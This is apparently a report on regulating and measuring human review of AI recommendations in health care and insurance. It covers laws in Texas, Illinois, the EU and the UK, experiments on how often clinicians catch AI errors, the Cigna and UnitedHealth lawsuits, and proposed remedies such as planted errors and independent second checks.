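The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price wants the FDA to test how well AI systems perform with minimal supervision, and wants experts to check random samples of their work later. That would suit clinics with few specialists, but some errors would reach patients before anyone found them.

A few states regulate the clinician directly. The American Medical Association describes a Texas law, SB 1188, under which practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they tell their patients and review all records created with it. A doctor could still start treatment on an AI recommendation and review the record that evening, so this is not quite the same as requiring approval before anyone acts. Illinois's HB 1806, signed in August 2025, comes closer. It bars therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans unless a licensed professional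 reviews and approves them, but it doesn't apply to physicians.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

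Neither article contains a general requirement for approval before action. A nurse who watches an automatic system and can interrupt it may satisfy both. The Act has a strict approval rule only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The drafters evidently chose not to extend this rule to diagnosis or home care.

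Article 26 still goes further than many American laws by making the employer responsible for giving reviewers authority and support. A hospital that appoints a junior doctor to oversee a system but punishes the doctor for every override would struggle to show that it had complied.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to two different dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the sensitive uses that the Act lists separately. These include systems with which public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services, including health care, and systems that prioritise emergency patients.
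- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, which includes many medical devices.

A public agency's tool for cutting home care hours would normally have to meet the first deadline, and the thyroid tool would normally have to meet the second. The list of sensitive uses also covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not a private insurer's refusal to pay for a particular treatment. This part of the Act therefore largely omits the type of decision that American states have regulated most.

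### Decisions about individual people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of home care would usually count as such an effect. The exceptions are for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision, though it may already have taken effect by then. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses health data.

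Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software proposes cutting a man's care from 20 hours to 14 and a social worker approves the cut, Article 22 may not apply. An agency could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to sign every recommendation.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human oversight must be meaningful and not a "token gesture". They added that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning might apply to a home care score that social workers almost always accept,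 though the case concerned credit, and care decisions often involve more evidence.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

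UK law now allows more decisions by software alone than before, as long as the organisation informs the person and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. Most decisions about treatment or home care use such data, so the change matters less in health and social care than in lending.

### What counts as an adequate review

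Most of these laws are clearer about who must review a recommendation than about how. California and Washington come closest to describing the review itself, because they list what the reviewer must consider. Neither list includes the software's reasoning or its error rate. A reviewer could look briefly at each item and claim to have considered it.

WISeR has the same weakness. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, critics argue that WISeR's clinician requirement can't overcome automation bias. The European guidelines set a better standard, but they interpret the GDPR and aren't legislation. They also don't specify how a court should tell whether someone really considered all the data.

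It would be difficult for a law to define adequate review precisely. A minimum of ten minutes per file would be too long for a request with one missing form and too short for a patient with five chronic illnesses. Reviewers could also leave the file open while they did something else. It may be easier to require evidence about how reviewers behave across many cases, such as how often they disagree with the software and how often appeals overturn their decisions.

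Some states have begun to collect part of this evidence. Colorado will require audit logs, and the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an automated system at any time. Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of their refusals made with help from AI. An insurer could report that AI helped with 60% of its refusals and that a licensed professional reviewed every one, but those figures wouldn't show whether any reviewer had ever disagreed with the software.

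## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

In experiments, reviewers have caught anything from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the mistakes in AI recommendations. Researchers usually measure this by showing clinicians a mix of sound recommendations and ones known to be wrong, then counting how many of the wrong ones the clinicians refuse or correct. A hospital can rarely measure it from ordinary records, because an error that everyone missed looks the same in the log as a correct recommendation.

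A catch rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Interpreting it also requires the share of sound recommendations that the same reviewers rejected. Only some of the experiments provide both figures.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The most encouraging result comes from a mock hospital ward in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, gave 38 intensive care physicians a mannequin to treat, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and went through the same steps for each one:

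1. The physician assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.
2. A screen showed doses that supposedly came from an AI system. In fact the researchers had written them.
3. The physician chose the doses again, and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

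Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were far too high or too low, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Even without time pressure, they would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 92%, which also counts cases in which the physician didn't stop the unsafe dose but asked for senior help. Counting these cases is reasonable if a senior colleague is available and spots the problem, but no senior colleague took part in the experiment. It is also unfair to compare the 92% with the 29% refusal rate for safe advice, which leaves out requests for help. Physicians asked for help in 36% of the safe cases, so counting those requests as refusals would raise the rate for safe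 advice to between 36% and 65%.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for half of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations on it or go back to the chart or the monitor. Most likely, they recognized unsafe advice just by noticing that the suggested dose was far from the one they had just chosen.

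Counting stopped recommendations also misses some of the AI's influence. Physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's recommendation. They changed their noradrenaline doses more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so a physician could refuse a recommendation and still adjust the dose towards it.

### What happens to 1,000 recommendations

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right recommendations that reviewers refuse. Then, as shares of all recommendations:

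- errors that pass review = *e* × (1 − *d*)
- sound recommendations lost = (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a hospital's software makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. If its reviewers behave like the physicians in London, they stop 83% of the wrong recommendations (*d*) and refuse 29% of the sound ones (*f*). They would stop about 42 wrong recommendations, let about 8 through, and refuse about 276 of the 950 sound ones.

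Expert review lowers the share of wrong recommendations among those that take effect from 5% to about 1.2%. But only about one in eight of the recommendations that reviewers refuse is wrong, so an approver who follows up every refusal will spend most of that time on correct recommendations.

Here *f* counts every refusal of good advice, including harmless ones, whereas the inequality in the discussion of ethical risks counted only those that led to a wrong decision. If the reviewers replace all 42 bad recommendations with good decisions, review does more harm than good only if more than 42 of the 276 refusals (about 15%) lead to equally serious mistakes.

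For drug doses in sepsis, the true share could be well below that. The physicians all chose doses before seeing the AI's, and their choices varied widely even though they had the same information. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient. A physician who refuses one safe dose and gives another has probably done no harm, and can change it an hour later. The experiment can't confirm this, because a mannequin doesn't get better or worse depending on the dose.

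Other refusals do more harm, such as dismissing a correct cancer warning, because the doctor usually has no other safe option. Refusals would also do more harm if the software recommended better doses than doctors do. Festor and colleagues point out that a system designed to improve on current practice will sometimes recommend unusual treatment, so a reviewer has to distinguish a better dose from a dangerous one when both look unusual.

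### Wrong suggestions on scans

Results for mammograms are much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

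| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures also imply how often radiologists rejected correct suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists changed a correct suggestion to a wrong grade about 20% of the time, and they corrected wrong suggestions at the same rate. They may have noticed more errors than this, since a radiologist can reject a wrong grade and then choose another wrong one.

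The experiment is a few years old, but its design is the bigger limitation. It used no real AI system, no patient was waiting for a result, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Sánchez considers it good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not an estimate of how often this happens in routine screening.

A missing flag can mislead a reviewer too. In a 2026 study that Sánchez also describes, Taib and colleagues had ten NHS breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, which suggests that the AI led them to miss cancers they would otherwise have found. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. But unlike the figures from Dratsch and colleagues, these results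 include a comparison with the same readers working unaided.

Exaggerated respect for computers doesn't seem to explain all of this, because wrong advice from people can also mislead physicians. When Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice in 2021, it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In the London experiment, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind after one of the unsafe recommendations. Two junior physicians who had stopped the dose gave in and allowed it.

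### Errors in fluent text

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors against a language model's mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half could see the model's original recommendations, while the other half could see a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

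The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group with errors. Reading a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest. Half of the recommendations in the group with errors were sound, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

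GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so a newer model wouldn't necessarily have changed the result. A bigger weakness is that every participant had taken the 20-hour training course. The course didn't prevent the problem, but the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial was also small. Its results cover 44 participants, although its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

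Reviewing draft replies to patients is closer to approval before action, because the doctor decides whether to send a finished text. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since a larger share of physicians missed the errors, some must have edited a draft but left the mistake in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the physician found the problem. Similarly, physicians' edits to g-AMIE's drafts didn't reliably improve the diagnosis. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient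 portal messages* quotes the researchers' finding that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

A more recent experiment reports both rates used in the formula. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 short written cases. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

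After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly. This feedback doesn't seem to have made them better at spotting errors. After four correct recommendations, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one. They accepted the remaining ten wrong recommendations 51% of the time, though the later cases may have been harder.

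The study provides limited evidence about doctors because most participants were nurses, whose usual work may not include diagnosis, and the researchers relied on a survey company's panel without checking anyone's professional credentials. They also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Leaving those out changes the results only slightly, to 52% of wrong recommendations accepted and 13% of right ones rejected.

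The next table applies the rates from three experiments to 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. For the radiologists, an error counts as caught only if they gave the right grade.

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Sound recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care physicians (Festor and colleagues) | 42 | 8 | 276 |
| Mostly nurses (Choudhury and colleagues) | 25 | 25 | 156 |
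| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 23 | 27 | 168 |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 10 | 40 | 193 |

The intensive care physicians caught the most errors, but they also refused the most good advice. They were about three times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a right one, as were the participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. Some of the physicians' higher catch rate may therefore come from being more willing to refuse any recommendation, rather than from being better at spotting errors.

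### Why the results differ

The size of the error probably explains much of this. Doctors disagree so much about doses in sepsis that Festor and colleagues could call a dose unsafe only if it was extreme. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped. A moderately excessive dose would be harder to catch, and experts might not agree that it was a mistake. A mammogram reading that is one grade off, or a plausible but wrong diagnosis, stands out less than a dose that nobody would normally give.

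The intensive care physicians could also compare the AI's dose with their own. Because they all chose a dose first, the experiment can't show how much this helped, and other studies suggest that it isn't always enough. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and students to judge X-rays of arms and hands before seeing an AI's opinion. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

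Doctors can be very willing to change their first answer after seeing AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with a possible heart problem. The physicians answered four questions, then could revise their answers after seeing or consulting GPT-4's advice. Their scores rose by 18 percentage points. The advice was mostly good, so the experiment didn't test whether the physicians would catch errors, but the same willingness to change would be dangerous if the advice were bad.

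Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice helps an approver only if that judgement is better than the AI's. The right answer to the first question was to give the patient aspirin and send them to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose this, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers later repeated the question with a newer version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test too, which would have matched the mistake most of the physicians had already made.

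*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify independently. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI helps more in some tasks than in others. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis written in confident prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but Sánchez says none of the studies he reviewed tested it directly.

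Experience has a less consistent effect than the mammogram results suggest. In the London experiment, junior and senior physicians stopped similar shares of the unsafe recommendations. The main difference was that juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. A junior doctor who knows when to ask may be as safe an approver as a senior one, provided that someone is available to consult, including overnight.

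The evidence on whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they have more time is weaker than one might expect. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes per case, and the AI's errors still misled them. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and half had no fixed limit, and both groups accepted about 50% of the wrong recommendations. But the groups saw different sets of cases, so the limit might have made a difference if the cases had been the same. These studies therefore don't show that an insurer's reviewer with two minutes per file does as well as one with twenty.

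### Reviewers' confidence

Approvers' own doubts are an unreliable guide to which decisions they should escalate. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted each recommendation. On average, participants trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them. Many may have had a doubt that was too slight to act on.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 experiment with a tool that helps clinicians diagnose autism, found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it didn't. They were somewhat more confident when using the tool, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence didn't depend on whether the tool was right.

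Epocrates reports that 75% of the physicians who reviewed draft messages considered the drafts safe, even though most of the physicians had just missed errors in them. A hospital that surveys its approvers to find out whether review is working could therefore get a reassuring answer from people who are missing most of the mistakes.

### From experiments to ordinary care

In these experiments, between about a fifth and a half of the recommendations shown to reviewers were wrong. Software in ordinary use should be wrong much less often. Clinicians may grow less watchful when errors are rare, so they could catch a smaller share of them than in an experiment. They would probably also reject fewer sound recommendations. The worked example assumes that physicians who faced errors in one case in three would behave the same way with errors in one case in 20, and the London experiment provides no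 evidence for that.

The hospital may not know its software's error rate either. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians may have been right to dismiss many of those alerts, but they couldn't tell from individual alerts how badly the model performed overall.

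Catch rates could also fall if doctors who rely on software lose some of their own skill, as Emanuel and colleagues fear. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for other procedures. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after the tool's introduction, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

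Results from real breast screening are more encouraging. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support increased the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 for standard reading. These results don't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. But if automation bias had been as damaging in practice as it was in the laboratory, AI-supported screening would probably have done worse.

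The formula helps to explain how patients can still do well when reviewers are easily misled. The number of errors that get through depends on the software's error rate as much as on the reviewers. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers who catch only half of its errors let five through in every 1,000 recommendations. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, the intensive care physicians would let about eight through, despite their much higher catch rate.

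## What makes a review more than a signature?

An approver's signature protects a patient only if the approver would have refused a wrong recommendation, and if the refusal would have stopped it from taking effect. The signature alone doesn't show whether either was true. This problem is central to two lawsuits in the United States, in which patients accuse a health insurer of promising that clinicians would make its decisions and then leaving them to software.

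### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review some of the bills it receives for treatment. The patients suing the company allege that PxDx lets doctors refuse payment in batches of hundreds or thousands, without opening a file, when treatments don't match preset criteria. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the news organisation ProPublica cited documents when it reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals would have taken 100 hours of doctors' time.

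Cigna disputes this account and has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* (Hilton) quotes the company's statement that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to issue the refusals. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also held that the patients had adequately alleged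 a breach of the California law that reserves these refusals for licensed professionals.

The 1.2-second figure is still an allegation. Courthouse News explains that a judge at this stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible legal claim, not whether it succeeds. The judge's one factual finding, which favoured Cigna, was that three of the six named plaintiffs had never had their claims reviewed by PxDx, so they couldn't sue over its use. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again. The court issued a *Scheduling Order* (2025) that June for the remaining claims.

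### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans, and the families of some who have died, allege that it ended cover based on these forecasts instead of doctors' decisions. Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* describes their allegation that the tool overrode physicians. Federal Medicare law ruled out most of their claims. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

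According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 physicians called medical directors. The memorandum says that coordinators can approve a stay but can't refuse one. It says that if they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they pass the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on nH Predict.

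If this account is accurate, the software doesn't make refusals, but it could still influence them. Coordinators use it to help set the date of a patient's next review, and a patient reviewed on day 14 can lose cover earlier than one reviewed on day 20. The company says coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgement, so the size of any effect would depend on how often they depart from the software's forecast.

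The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced both together, the increase can't be used to separate the effect of naviHealth's reviewers from that of the software. It also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

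It is also unproven whether the company pressed staff to keep to the forecasts. The plaintiffs asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its employees, and the court ordered the company to produce those covering the coordinators and medical directors who make these recommendations. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. That date may slip, because on 1 September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

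### Four conditions for a real review

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician isn't enough for meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the four conditions they think such oversight needs: knowledge of the AI system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene.

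A simple calculation shows why one missing condition can undo the others. Let *n* be the share of wrong recommendations that approvers notice, *r* the share of those that they go on to refuse, and *t* the share of those refusals that take effect in time. The share of errors that review stops is then

*n* × *r* × *t*

If approvers notice 80% of errors, refuse 75% of the ones they notice, and 90% of their refusals take effect in time, review stops only 54% of errors. Knowledge and time mostly affect how many errors approvers notice, authority mostly affects how many of those they refuse, and the practical ability to intervene mostly affects how many refusals take effect in time. An organisation that knows only the final figure can't tell which of these conditions to improve.

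Approvers need to know what the system is for and where it tends to fail. AMIA wants AI tools to carry something like a drug label, with indications and contraindications. It also points out that clinicians are trained in medicine, not computation, so it is unrealistic to expect them to understand the algorithm itself.

Attending a course is a poor test of knowledge, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training and the AI's errors still misled them. A hospital could instead give each approver 20 past cases, some showing the tool's known weaknesses, and ask which outputs they would distrust. An approver who distrusts good outputs as often as bad ones hasn't learned anything useful about the tool.

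**Time.** Suppose an approver works an eight-hour shift and spends an hour of it on breaks and handovers, which leaves 420 minutes for reviews.

| Minutes per case | Cases one approver can review in a shift | Shifts needed for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | about 5 |
| 5 | 84 | about 12 |
| 10 | 42 | about 24 |
| 20 | 21 | about 48 |

At the alleged PxDx speed of 1.2 seconds per case, one approver could get through 21,000 cases in seven hours. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 85 doctors doing nothing else for two months.

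The table overstates how many cases an approver can finish in a shift because it allows the same time for every case, whether approved or refused. The intensive care physicians in the London experiment would have refused about 32% of recommendations if 5% had been wrong. At that rate, if each refusal took an extra ten minutes to write up and follow through, an approver who spent five minutes on each review would finish about 51 cases in a shift instead of 84.

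An organisation can test whether approvers have enough time by working out how long it takes to read a typical file, then counting the approvals made faster than that. If reading takes four minutes, a 30-second approval was almost certainly nominal, though a slow approval is weaker evidence that the approver reviewed the file properly. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls having enough time "cognitive space", which is a better name because an approver interrupted six times in ten minutes has less than ten minutes for the review.

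An approver has **authority** if they can refuse a recommendation without asking permission and without suffering for it. The records that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce are a good guide to what an employer should check for itself. It should find out whether anyone's bonus depends on agreeing with the software, whether staff who often override it get worse appraisals or shifts than colleagues with similar cases, and how often managers reverse a refusal and whether they give a clinical reason. An employer that has never checked can't be confident that its approvers feel free to refuse.

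**Practical ability to intervene.** A refusal is useless if the action goes ahead anyway. *Preventive governance* argues that clinicians must be able to change, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. A hospital can test this by creating an order for a fictional patient, having the approver refuse it, and checking whether anything reached the pharmacy. A council could do the same with a cut in home care and check whether the care agency's rota changed.

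The approver also needs a way to treat the patient without the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, lists the ability to proceed safely when the system is unavailable as one of its requirements for meaningful oversight. The obvious test is to switch the software off for a morning, with extra staff on hand, and see whether the clinic still works.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

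The evidence for having approvers write down their own opinion first is disappointing, even though this seems like the most natural cure for automation bias because it stops them from simply copying the software. The physicians in the London experiment did this and still changed nearly half of their prescriptions after seeing the AI's doses. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* did no better when they assessed the case before the AI did.

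The stronger reason to have approvers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's is that it leaves a record. If an approver's first answer was right and the final one was wrong, the AI's recommendation probably caused the error, and an organisation can count how often that happens. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Answering first also gives approvers regular practice at working unaided.

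This approach means the approver has to do nearly all the work the software was supposed to save, and it can't work when the approver has no independent way to form a view. A sensible compromise would be to require it only for the most dangerous decisions and a random sample of the rest.

### Giving reasons for acceptance too

Many procedures make refusing a recommendation more work than accepting it. The endocrinologist in the *BMJ* case, for example, could have avoided most of the paperwork by agreeing with the tool. At the end of a long clinic, the extra work could easily decide a borderline case.

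Requiring a reason for both removes the incentive, but approvers may paste "agree with AI assessment" into every file or get another program to write something longer. It would be harder to fake a reason if approvers had to name one fact from the examination or the record that supports the decision and doesn't appear in the software's output. An auditor could then check whether the fact is true and how often the same sentence appears in different patients' files. This remedy is plausible and would take little effort, but the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on trials.

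### Planted errors

An organisation can also slip recommendations it knows are wrong into approvers' queues and count how many they refuse. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Of all the remedies, this one comes closest to measuring whether approvers catch wrong recommendations.

Estimating how often one approver catches errors takes many planted errors. If an approver catches 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. But if one case in 100 contains a planted error and the approver reviews 84 cases a shift, seeing 100 planted errors would take about 119 shifts, or roughly half a year of full-time work. A team of ten could reasonably estimate its overall catch rate in about 12 shifts each, but it would be unfair to use the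 same data to rank the members.

The method has risks that airports don't face. If an approver accepts a planted recommendation, the software must stop it before it reaches a patient, because a fake overdose could kill someone. In social care, a planted recommendation to cut a client's care hours could frighten the family if a worker rang to discuss it, so fictional clients are safer.

The organisation also has to vary the errors it plants. If all of them are absurd doses, approvers will learn to spot absurd doses but may still miss an allergy that a summary left out. Some of the planted recommendations should be unusual but correct. Otherwise, approvers could score perfectly by refusing anything unusual, a habit that would lead them to refuse correct recommendations in real cases.

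The tests may not make approvers better at reviewing, since feedback after every decision didn't seem to help the participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment.

### Limits on volume

A cap on the number of cases per shift makes a proper review possible by stopping an employer from meeting a review requirement with a few exhausted people. But the experiments suggest that a cap won't do much by itself, since physicians with more than 12 minutes per case still followed wrong advice.

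Caps also create queues. Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations a day and eight approvers each review 84. They finish 672, which leaves 328 waiting, and after a five-day week the backlog is 1,640. If those are requests for treatment, patients could face delays like those in Medicare's WISeR trial. An organisation that adopts a cap therefore has to hire more approvers or find cases that can safely skip approval. If it can do neither, it should use the software for fewer decisions.

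### A second checker

Hospitals often have two nurses check a high-risk medicine before giving it. The second check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse holds up the syringe and says "five milligrams, all right?", the second knows what answer to expect. Much the same would happen if a second approver saw that a colleague had already accepted an AI recommendation.

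In theory, if two independent approvers each catch half of the errors and either can refuse a recommendation, together they catch 75%. But they also reject more correct recommendations. If each rejected 16.5% of them, as participants did in Choudhury and colleagues' study, together they would reject about 30%.

The 75% is probably too optimistic, because some errors are invisible to anyone who reads the same file. If 40% are of this kind, an approver who catches half of all errors is catching about 83% of the visible ones. A second approver with the same skill raises that to about 97%. This doubles the labour but raises the share of all errors caught only from 50% to 58%.

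g-AMIE's note that left out a patient's abdominal pain contained an error of this kind, which ten physicians could miss if none of them opened the transcript. So a second checker helps most when they look at different evidence, for example by ringing the patient while the first approver reads the notes. The second person can also make things worse, as the scripted nurse did in the London experiment.

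### Loss of skill

All of these remedies assume that approvers can recognise a mistake. Budzyń and colleagues' colonoscopy study raises the possibility that using AI makes them worse at this. After the study's centres introduced an AI tool, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in about a fifth fewer procedures than before.

The study is worrying but far from conclusive. A comparison with centres that hadn't introduced AI would have helped to rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors kept the skill but had got used to the software's prompts, and paid less attention when it was off. Inattention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though either could lead doctors to miss adenomas.

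One reply is that unaided skill doesn't matter if the AI is always on. Few people worry that doctors have become worse at long division. If doctors find more adenomas with AI than they ever did without it, patients are better off overall, even if the doctors' own ability declines.

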